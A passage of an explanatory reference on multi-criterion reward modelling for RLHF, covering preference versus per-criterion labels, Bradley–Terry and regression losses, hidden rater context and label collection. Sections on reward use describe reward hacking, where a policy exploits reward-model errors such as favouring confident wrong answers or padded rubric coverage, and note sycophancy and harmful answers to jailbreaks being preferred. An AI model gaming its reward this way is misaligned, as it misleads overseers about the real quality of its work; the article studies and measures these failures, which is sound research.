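# Multi-criterion reward modelling: one preference label or a separate reward for each criterion

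## One score or several: the choice and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on people's judgements of its answers. People compare or rate a sample of answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its scores as the training signal for the policy. A good answer has to meet several criteria, such as helpfulness and safety, and these can conflict. Developers therefore have to decide whether to ask people for one verdict on the whole answer or a verdict on each criterion, and whether to train one reward model or several on those verdicts.

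*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two answers to the question of how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Answer B does what the user asked, and is more complete and better organised. A crowdworker asked for an overall label, meaning a single verdict on which answer is better, will probably enter "A over B". That label doesn't record that B was more helpful or that A won on safety. A worker who cared more about following the request would enter "B over A", which would also leave out how the answers compared on each criterion.

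Dai and colleagues instead collected criterion labels, which are verdicts on one criterion at a time. For this pair, the worker enters "B over A" for helpfulness and "A over B" for harmlessness. The worker also checks each answer against 14 categories of harm and marks it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Here the worker marks A safe and B unsafe. The harmlessness comparison alone doesn't show whether either answer is safe, since two answers can both be unsafe while one is worse.

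People can also rate each answer on its own. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on the HelpSteer dataset, for which annotators scored every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The list doesn't include safety, so an annotator would have had no field in which to note what was wrong with answer B. Splitting the label therefore helps only with the criteria that the dataset's designers include.

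### From judgements to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a layer attached that outputs one number in place of a next-word prediction, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The model takes a prompt and an answer, and produces its score at the answer's last token. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer people chose. Developers run the model on both answers and adjust its weights so that the chosen answer scores higher. They usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

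To turn "higher" into something a computer can optimise, developers assume a formula that links scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that A beats B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, gives

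$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of two points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Because only the gap matters, scores of 4 and 3 give the same prediction as scores of −7 and −8. A single score from such a model therefore has no meaning unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

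The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

When the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. When it scores one point below, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes harder to correct the order. This version of the loss treats narrow and overwhelming preferences alike, so some developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer the winner and subtract a margin from the score gap before computing the loss. In Lambert's example, ratings of 5 for the chosen answer and 2 for the rejected one give a margin of 3, so the model has to separate the two scores by 3 more points to reach the same loss.

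Dai and colleagues train a model of harmfulness, which they call a cost model, on the harmlessness comparisons, so that more harmful answers get higher scores. They also use the safe and unsafe marks, adding a term to the loss that treats each mark as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, whose score they fix at zero. Comparisons between real answers alone cannot supply this zero point. With it, a cost of 2 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that the answer is unsafe.

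Ratings call for a different loss. A regression reward model learns to predict the marks people gave, and training minimises the squared difference between prediction and mark, added up over the criteria:

$$L = \sum_{k} (\hat r_k - r_k)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the human mark on criterion $k$ and $\hat r_k$ is the model's prediction. Suppose annotators gave an answer 3 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and the model predicts 2.5 and 2. The squared errors are 0.25 and 1, so the loss is 1.25 and most of the correction goes to verbosity. The predictions stay on the annotators' own scale, so a developer can interpret one without comparing it to a second answer, provided the annotators use the scale consistently.

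According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the same course, almost everyone still trains on comparisons in practice and keeps ratings as supplementary data. But the two kinds of model can be used together. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares Bradley–Terry and regression models, and also combines them by starting a Bradley–Terry model from the weights of a regression model.

### What the score is used for

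Once developers have a reward model, they can train the policy without asking a person about each new answer. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this loop as Anthropic ran it, with 137,000 prompts from its human data and another 369,000 that a language model had written. The quantity they maximised was

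$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy})$$

The first term is the reward model's score. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from the model it started as. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's; it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001, so a divergence of 50 reduced the reward by only 0.05 points, and they thought the penalty might have been unnecessary in their case.

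Developers can also use the same score without training the policy, which takes less compute. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the top one. Bai and colleagues most often used 16 answers when they gathered data this way. Developers can then fine-tune the policy on the top-scoring answers, which is called rejection sampling. Wang and colleagues repeat this procedure over several rounds.

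In both uses, the reward model only estimates human judgement, so optimisation also favours answers that score well by mistake. In reward hacking, the policy raises its score by exploiting such mistakes while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Bai and colleagues give an example of such a mistake from a test with two human-written answers to a question about how United States presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a web search, while the other gives a long, confident account with the wrong number of electors. Their reward models scored the confident account much higher. A policy that happened to answer in the same way during training would have been rewarded for it.

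Bai and colleagues looked for hacking without collecting new labels by splitting their comparisons into halves and training a separate reward model on each. They trained the policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to train the policy gave higher scores on average. This gap suggests that the policy is fitting the peculiarities of one reward model. Agreement between the scores is weaker evidence that there is no hacking, because two models trained on similar data can share the same errors. The drift penalty is a partial defence, since it keeps the policy closer to the sort of answers that people labelled.

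Reward hacking can occur even without a trained reward model. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the case where a general language model grades answers against written criteria. Rewarding an answer for covering the listed points lets a policy pad its answers, so the paper proposes combining coverage with precision, which measures whether each part of an answer is necessary and factually correct.

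### Two decisions and four designs

Splitting the labels by criterion and splitting the models by criterion are separate decisions, though people who discuss multi-criterion rewards often conflate them. Anthropic's work in 2022 split the labels but not the model. In conversations that were requests for help, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers, and in conversations that were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful. Each pair was therefore labelled on only one criterion, but Bai and colleagues pooled both sets to train a single-score model, a reward model with one output. The serial-killer answers, had they come up, would have been labelled for either helpfulness or harmlessness, depending on the worker's task.

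Experiments that change both decisions at once are hard to interpret. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had annotators label the same pairs of answers with one verdict that trades helpfulness off against harmlessness, and also with an independent verdict on each. This is close to ideal for comparing labels. But to train policies, they used the single verdicts with an ordinary reward model, and the double verdicts with two models and a training method that treats safety as a constraint. If the resulting policies differ, the cause could be the labels, the number of models or the way the scores were combined.

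Developers can also replace the trained reward model with a judge model, a general language model that they prompt to grade answers. It needs no reward training. Developers usually give it a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights. They must still choose between one verdict and several. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) distinguishes a judge that compares two answers on one criterion at a time from a holistic judge that considers all the criteria and returns a single verdict.

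Four designs follow, and most systems resemble one of them.

| Design | What people supply | What produces the score | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall label, single-score model | One verdict per pair | One trained model with one output | One number | Ji and colleagues, single verdicts |
| Criterion labels, multi-output model | A rating or verdict on each criterion | One trained model with a shared body and an output for each criterion | A number for each criterion | Wang and colleagues |
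| Criterion labels, separate models | A rating or verdict on each criterion | An independently trained model for each criterion | A number for each criterion | Dai and colleagues |
| Written criteria, judge model | A rubric | A general model with a grading prompt | A grade for each criterion, or one for the whole rubric | *Rubric Curriculum RL* |

Anthropic's 2022 mixture falls between the rows because it combines criterion labels with a single-score model. When reward modelling produces several scores, developers also need a combination rule, a formula that turns them into the single number used in training.

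The designs need different amounts of labelling. For the opening pair, an overall label takes one decision from the worker, while the scheme of Dai and colleagues takes two comparisons and two safety marks. Human data is expensive even without separate labels for each criterion. Lambert puts a typical contract with a labelling company at about half a million dollars, and says buyers throw away much of the early batches while they work out what to ask for.

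Scoring each criterion separately can also take more computation, because every answer that the policy writes in training needs a score. Two separate models require two passes over each answer, and both must be held in memory. A multi-output model reads the answer once and adds only a small layer for each further criterion. A judge model may need a separate call for each criterion, in which case scoring 16 answers to one prompt on five criteria would take 80 calls.

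Reward models also need upkeep. As the policy improves, its answers stop resembling the ones people labelled, and the reward model becomes less reliable on them. Bai and colleagues responded by collecting new comparisons and retraining roughly every week for about five weeks. With separate models, each criterion may need its own new labels and retraining. Editing a rubric is less work, but somebody still has to notice that it is out of date.

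Advocates of separate scores weigh interpretability against these costs. A developer who sees that answer B scored high on helpfulness and high on harm can tell why it lost, and can change the balance between the two without collecting the labels again. A single verdict allows neither, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that a holistic label alone cannot show which criterion led to the preference. Interpretability is still only a claimed benefit, because the developer chooses each output's name, and an output named "safety" may track something else, such as whether the answer contains a refusal.

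The designs came into use over about four years. In 2022, Anthropic trained one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In 2023, Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, Dai and colleagues separated reward from cost, and HelpSteer's ratings appeared. Wang and colleagues built their multi-output model on similar ratings in 2024. Rubrics with judge models followed from 2025.

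## What a single preference label records and what it leaves out

An overall label takes one of two values, so it carries at most one bit of information however many criteria the rater considered. With only two options, a rater can also easily pick the better answer for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with judge models that write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. When the verdict was correct, 20–30% of the critiques contained an error, or dwelt on a minor point and missed the main fault. Such mismatches were rare on mathematics problems, where a bad method seldom leads to the right number. The percentages are approximate because another language model checked each critique by comparing it with a human one.

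### How much one criterion contributes to the label

A theorem in *Rubric Curriculum RL* puts a figure on what an overall label loses, which the paper calls criterion dilution. Suppose that two answers differ in quality by a gap $\Delta_m$ on criterion $m$. A rater who judges only that criterion prefers the first answer with probability

$$p_{\text{crit}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

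This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a slope $\beta$ added to represent rater noise. If $\beta$ is high, raters nearly always pick the better answer, and if it is near zero, they choose almost at random. A rater who gives an overall label weighs all $K$ criteria, with weights $\alpha$ that add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{all}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m)\big)$$

Here $Z_m$ is the weighted sum of the gaps on all the other criteria.

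Fisher information measures how precisely a label pins down an unknown quantity, in this case $\Delta_m$. With many labels, the variance of a good estimate is roughly one divided by the total information. For a choice between two options it equals $(p')^2/[p(1-p)]$, where $p'$ is the rate at which the probability changes as the gap grows. The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$ times whatever multiplies the gap, which is $\beta$ for the criterion label and $\beta\alpha_m$ for the overall label. Substituting these gives

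$$I_{\text{crit}} = \beta^2\, p_{\text{crit}}(1-p_{\text{crit}}), \qquad I_{\text{all}} = \beta^2 \alpha_m^2\, p_{\text{all}}(1-p_{\text{all}})$$

When raters split about evenly both overall and on criterion $m$, an overall label carries $\alpha_m^2$ times as much information about that criterion as a label on the criterion itself, where $\alpha_m$ is the criterion's weight. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, this fraction is $1/K^2$, or 1/25 for five criteria.

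The fraction depends on the even split. For five equal criteria, it can lie anywhere from about 0.014 to 0.11 if both probabilities stay between 10% and 90%. It rises to about 1 if 99% of raters agree on the criterion but split evenly on the overall verdict, because one more label on a question that nearly everybody answers the same way adds very little.

The theorem also assumes the same $\beta$ for both kinds of label, but people might judge a narrow question more consistently than a whole answer, or less consistently if the criterion is vague. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) as the rater's attention times the quality gap, plus a default leaning. A 73% preference has log-odds of about 1, which fits a gap of 1 with full attention, a gap of 4 with a quarter of the attention,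 or no gap and a default leaning of 1. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The theorem also treats $Z_m$ as fixed, which makes the overall label look more informative than it is. For a single pair of answers, no number of overall labels can separate $Z_m$ from $\alpha_m\Delta_m$.

### The same number of labels, spent two ways

The 1/25 figure compares one overall label with one criterion label. Because an overall label gives information about all five criteria and a criterion label about only one, a fair comparison holds the total number of labels constant. The calculation below, which is this reference's own, applies the theorem's formulas to 1,000 labels, with five equally weighted criteria, a slope of 1 and choices near 50/50.

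| | 1,000 overall labels | 200 labels on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Information per label on one criterion | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Labels that bear on that criterion | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total information on that criterion | 10 | 50 |
| Variance of the equally weighted total | 0.004 | 0.004 |

So at equal label counts, criterion labels carry five times as much information about each part, not 25 times, and they give no advantage on the total. Each overall label carries 0.25 units of information about the total, so 1,000 of them carry 250 units, and the estimate of the total has a variance of 1/250. With criterion labels, the estimate of each gap has a variance of 1/50, and averaging five independent estimates divides that by five, which also gives 1/250.

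Splitting the labels among the criteria gives information about each criterion but does not make the estimate of the total more precise, and even matching the precision of overall labels requires known weights. Suppose that one criterion has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each. If a developer still collects 200 labels on each, the correctly weighted total has a variance of 0.008, twice that of overall labels. Collecting 600 labels on the main criterion and 100 on each of the others reduces the variance to 0.004, but a developer must know the weights to plan that split.

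Overall preference labels can be used to set the weights for separate criteria. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate models on about a dozen principles and weighted them by logistic regression on a set of human preferences. Only the model that scored answers for avoiding sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement) got a negative weight, because people had tended to choose the more sycophantic answers. Setting that weight to zero made the combined score slightly worse at predicting human choices, though a developer might want to do so anyway. Training on the overall labels alone would have mixed this preference for sycophancy into the reward.

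The five-fold advantage also depends on criterion labels and overall labels being equally noisy. If raters judge single criteria less consistently, so that the slope for criterion labels is below about 0.45 while the slope for overall labels stays at 1, overall labels carry more information even about individual criteria. The calculation doesn't account for the time raters need for each label.

### Recovering the parts from varied pairs

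A developer can learn more from overall labels when they cover many different pairs, provided the developer can measure how the answers differ on each criterion. Suppose the log-odds of a choice equal $w_1$ times an answer's lead in correctness plus $w_2$ times its lead in brevity. In one pair, an answer leads by one point in correctness and ties on brevity, and 73% of people prefer it. The log-odds are about 1, so $w_1 = 1$. In another pair, one answer leads by one point on both criteria, but only 62% prefer it. The log-odds are about 0.5, so $w_2 = -0.5$, and people evidently like longer answers.

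This works because the ratio of the correctness gap to the brevity gap varies from pair to pair. If every answer that led in correctness led by the same amount in brevity, the labels would determine only the sum, $w_1 + w_2 = 0.5$. Weights of 1 and −0.5 would then fit as well as 0.25 and 0.25, however many overall labels were collected.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) uses a quantity called connectivity to measure how much the compared answers vary. When the score is a weighted sum of measured features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, and it is zero if some combination of the features never varies between the answers compared. The paper's upper bound on the error in score differences is inversely proportional to connectivity, so the bound grows without limit as connectivity approaches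 zero.

They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a general-instruction dataset. The two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to the test data, and their models reached 74–75% accuracy. The model trained on SHP, the dataset with the highest connectivity, reached 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training pairs, which had lower connectivity than SHP but larger score gaps, reached 82%. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the test labels came from another reward model, but the results fit the theory that both variety and clear score gaps help.

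Strong correlation between criteria can make a single-score model less accurate well before the correlation is perfect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, used UltraFeedback's ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following to simulate a rater who weighted them 1/4 and 3/4. They trained single-score models on the resulting overall labels, varying the correlation between the two ratings. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the two ratings favoured different responses fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would hardly have noticed the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, high enough for the problem to arise in ordinary use.

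### Raters who apply different criteria

The calculations so far assume that all raters use the same weights. In practice the weights differ, and the reward model's inputs do not identify the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not among the reward model's inputs, including the criterion a rater applied and the rater's identity and circumstances.

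They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of all raters, whatever their criteria, who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

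In the earlier example, A refuses the question about becoming a serial killer and B complies. If half the raters judge helpfulness and half judge safety, the vote is even, and the model gives A and B the same score, as it would for two equally good answers. Suppose the dataset also contains C, a clumsier refusal that is worse than A on both criteria but still safer than B. All raters prefer A to C, while only those judging helpfulness prefer B to C. The average win rates are then 75% for A, 50% for B and 25% for C, so A outranks B. If the extra answer is instead an inferior version of B, the same arithmetic puts B at 75% and A at 50%. Which criterion prevails therefore depends on the other answers in the dataset, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

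The model averages people's choices, which don't show how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its mostly well-off users that people would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users are well off, and that including the information lowers each well-off user's benefit by 1 unit and raises each poorer user's by 10. Including it produces an average gain of 1.2 units, yet 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. A regression reward model trained on accurate ratings of benefit would converge on the average gain, but a model trained on comparisons may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average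 benefit when the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer. Differences over criteria usually don't behave like that, because they affect some answers far more than others.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Anthropic's 2022 data is a real example of hidden context, because a single-score model trained on all of it gets no indication of which comparisons were about helpfulness and which were about harmlessness. Bai and colleagues varied the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below 50%, the accuracy of guessing, when tested on the other kind, so they had learned something that tended to favour the response people had rejected. This is probably because, when a user asks for something dangerous,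 the answer that does more of what the user asked is usually also the more harmful one.

Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned both, and larger models depended less on the exact proportions. With the data fixed, Bai and colleagues also raised the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in the loss from 1 to 10. This reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a large model may in effect first identify the kind of request, then score the answer accordingly. If so, the prompt supplies much of the context that the labels omit. Conflict between criteria also seems to matter more than their number, since large models trained on a mixture of these comparisons and a set about summary quality did as well on both as models trained on each alone.

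Siththaranjan and colleagues later used the same dataset to test how hidden context affects safety. They collected pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher. They also tried distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that raters disagree about the answer or that their criteria conflict.

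| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ordinary scoring | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmlessness-only model performed at chance on helpfulness, not below it, so the reversal that Bai and colleagues observed didn't recur in that direction. The model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. Cautious scoring ranks each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of scores, which penalises answers that are good on one criterion and terrible on another. It roughly halved the failures relative to the single-score model but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. Learning the distribution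 without scoring cautiously gave slightly worse results. All these figures are for reward models choosing between existing answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train policies on these models.

Recording which criterion each rater applied may still not be enough. In Anthropic's data, the raters who judged harmlessness also wrote provocative prompts, so the type of prompt changed along with the criterion. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the data with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, and told their models which criterion applied. When they trained only on the original combinations, the accuracy of every model they tried fell to just under 55% on the others, such as helpfulness judged on a provocative prompt. Accuracy rose as they mixed in the other combinations. This favours having annotators judge each pair on both criteria, as Dai and colleagues did.

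### What disagreement can reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that when raters have to choose one answer, anonymous labels fit several explanations equally well. If raters split 50/50 over a pair, each may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody may have a preference but all had to choose anyway. Averaging more labels helps against random choice, but it would hide a real division between groups.

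Two changes to data collection separate these cases. An option to abstain shows how many people have no preference. Asking some raters the same question twice shows how much of the disagreement lasts:

$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

The two $D$ terms are the chances that two labels disagree, and $\tau$ measures persistent disagreement. If different raters disagree half the time and individual raters contradict themselves 20% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.6, out of a maximum of 1 for an evenly split pair. The formula assumes that repeated answers are independent given the rater's views, so if raters remember their first answer, disagreement would look more persistent than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data. Even a reliable $\tau$ shows only that a split persists, so the developer would still need criterion labels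 or written reasons to find out what people disagree about.

Asking raters for the best of three answers can also distinguish patterns of preference that look identical in pairwise votes. With two equally good compliant answers and one refusal, each answer wins a third of the time if every rater chooses at random. If half the raters judge only safety and half only helpfulness, the refusal wins half the time and each compliant answer a quarter. Every pairwise vote is 50/50 in both cases. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves the general point for a model in which the values people place on the answers follow a joint normal distribution. In that model, pairwise choices fit infinitely many patterns of correlation between the answers, whereas best-of-three choices determine the pattern.

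A similar gap affects distributional reward models. If a model describes each answer by a mean and a standard deviation, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both quantities, but that adding two judgements, each of whether an answer clears a set threshold, is enough. The safe and unsafe marks that Dai and colleagues collected are judgements of this kind, though they supply only one threshold.

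Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) instead let the rater mark two options as incomparable when each is better on a different criterion (*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*). Their model scores each option on several dimensions. The chance of a clear preference grows with the sum of the score differences, and the chance of "incomparable" grows with their spread. With two criteria and typical settings, the chance of a clear preference is about 88% when one option leads by 3 on both criteria, and the chance of "incomparable" is about 95% when it leads by 3 on one and trails by 3 on the other.

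This method extracts several scores from one question, but it has drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they require has a convex loss, so training can settle on a poor solution. The developer also has to specify the number of criteria in advance. The formula uses only the sum and the spread, so swapping two dimensions changes none of its predictions. The labels therefore can't show which dimension is safety and which is helpfulness.

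### Preferences that no single score can represent

Some preferences can't be represented by a single score. Suppose raters compare three answers two at a time on three criteria and prefer whichever wins on more of them.

| | Correctness | Safety | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose raters prefer whichever answer wins on more criteria. Answer A beats B on correctness and clarity, B beats C on correctness and safety, and C beats A on safety and clarity. No single score can match these preferences, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The cycle arises because counting wins ignores the size of each gap. Raters who instead add up weighted gaps, as the dilution theorem assumes, give each answer one total, and totals cannot form a cycle. Whether a single score can represent preferences over several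 criteria therefore depends on how raters combine them.

Hidden context can produce the same cycle even if no individual is inconsistent. If each rater picks one of the three criteria at random and judges by that alone, the preferred answer in each pair of the cycle wins two-thirds of the votes, or odds of 2 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry score exists only if each answer can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of its two numbers. Multiplying these ratios around a loop must give 1, since every number appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. Here the product is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so no Bradley–Terry score can match these odds.

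In such cases, training still returns the score whose predicted choices are closest to the data, as measured by KL divergence. In this example it would give A, B and C equal scores and predict 50% for every pair when the true figure is 67%. More data doesn't remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on synthetic preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry form, and on altered preferences that broke it but had the same closest score. With about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that fit and 6.6 for the altered ones, although both models had come close to the best available score. The altered preferences were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often human labels contain cycles.

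## Choosing the criteria and collecting the labels

A developer who wants labels on separate criteria has to choose the criteria, write a guideline for each one and decide what form the labels should take. A pilot, a small trial with real raters, then shows how much people agree and which criteria nearly always favour the same answer. The developer can reword, merge or drop criteria before paying for the full dataset. The pilot matters because a form with five rating fields may measure fewer than five different things, as NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets show.

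### Criteria that can conflict

Faults in existing data are a good source of criteria. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) chose the criteria for *HelpSteer* after working with Open Assistant, a dataset in which volunteers rated answers for quality, creativity and humour. Some of the answers they saw were wrong, incoherent, oversimplified or too long, so they asked raters about correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as overall helpfulness. Open Assistant's creativity and humour ratings were poor guides to quality, with correlations of 0.34 and −0.10 respectively.

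A criterion needs its own label only if it sometimes favours a different answer from the other criteria. The correlation between two criteria gives a rough idea of how often this happens. If the quality gaps between two answers follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the two criteria favour different answers in this share of pairs:

$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

If two criteria are uncorrelated, they favour different responses in half of the pairs. This share falls to 28% at a correlation of 0.63, the figure for truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback, and to 11% at 0.94. With a correlation of 0.94, a dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain only about 1,100 conflicts from which a reward model could learn how the criteria differ, and some of those would be labelling errors.

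Developers can choose prompts that make the criteria conflict more often. Dai and colleagues took most of their first prompts from public safety datasets, and from the second round onwards they also had researchers write prompts to provoke harmful answers. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict on such prompts. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers before annotation, so annotators rating safety would have had almost nothing to record.

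### A guideline for each criterion

The HelpSteer3 guidelines describe every level of every scale. For correctness, a 5 means that the answer is complete and contains nothing false, while a 3 means that it mixes correct and incorrect information. Checkboxes record particular faults, such as missing information or an unwarranted refusal. The guidelines also explain how to judge hard cases. For example, when the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England with the right date and city. The first answer contains more mistakes, but the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

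Guidelines also have to deal with overlap between criteria. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark the faulty parts of answers to factual questions. Each marked passage could have only one label, and irrelevance took priority over factual error. This rule spares workers from choosing between two labels that both apply, but a passage that is both false and irrelevant counts only as irrelevant. Workers labelled 76% of the marked passages irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% false or unverifiable, so the second figure understates how many were false.

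Even good definitions can be hard to apply. When Dai and colleagues first consulted their annotation team, they learned that workers might struggle to judge helpfulness while ignoring harm. The researchers wrote two guides, one on the 14 categories of harm and one on how ranking helpfulness differs from ranking harmlessness. Candidates then had to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time, and about 70 of 200 passed.

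Some criteria also need raters with special knowledge. NVIDIA removed prompts that contained code from HelpSteer2, its second dataset, because the annotators could not judge them. For HelpSteer3, it hired people with software engineering experience for the coding prompts, people with relevant degrees for science and mathematics, and fluent speakers for 13 languages other than English. The coding raters had to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style.

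### A format for each label

When each prompt has many answers, rating them takes less work than comparing every pair. For each criterion, four answers need four ratings or six comparisons, and ten answers need ten ratings or 45 comparisons. Wang and colleagues chose ratings for the first HelpSteer dataset partly for this reason.

A coarse rating scale misses small differences between answers. In HelpSteer2, about 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings. The annotators also compared the answers directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that they consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

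The meaning of a rating may also depend on what else the rater sees. Raters for the first HelpSteer scored each answer independently, while raters for HelpSteer2 scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that 26% of the variation in helpfulness ratings was between prompts in the first dataset, but almost none was in HelpSteer2. Perhaps raters who see two answers together score them relative to each other. If so, a 3 on one prompt need not mean the same quality as a 3 on another. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and how NVIDIA filtered the ratings, so the rating format may not be the cause.

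Criteria can differ in the format and amount of their data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For helpfulness, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. For safety, it used 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe". These formats suit the criteria because helpfulness is a matter of degree, while an answer usually either follows a safety rule or breaks it. DeepSeek judged helpfulness on the final summary that the user reads, and safety on the whole output, including the model's reasoning.

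Each general prompt in DeepSeek's data belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set. This saves labelling, but its weakness, as with Anthropic's 2022 data, is that the type of prompt changes along with the criterion.

### The cost of each extra criterion

Before judging anything, a rater has to read the prompt and the answers, and perhaps check some facts. Let $t_{\text{read}}$ be the time this takes and $t_{\text{judge}}$ the time for one judgement. The time needed to label one pair on $K$ criteria is then

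$$T_{\text{together}} = t_{\text{read}} + K\,t_{\text{judge}}, \qquad T_{\text{separate}} = K\,(t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{judge}})$$

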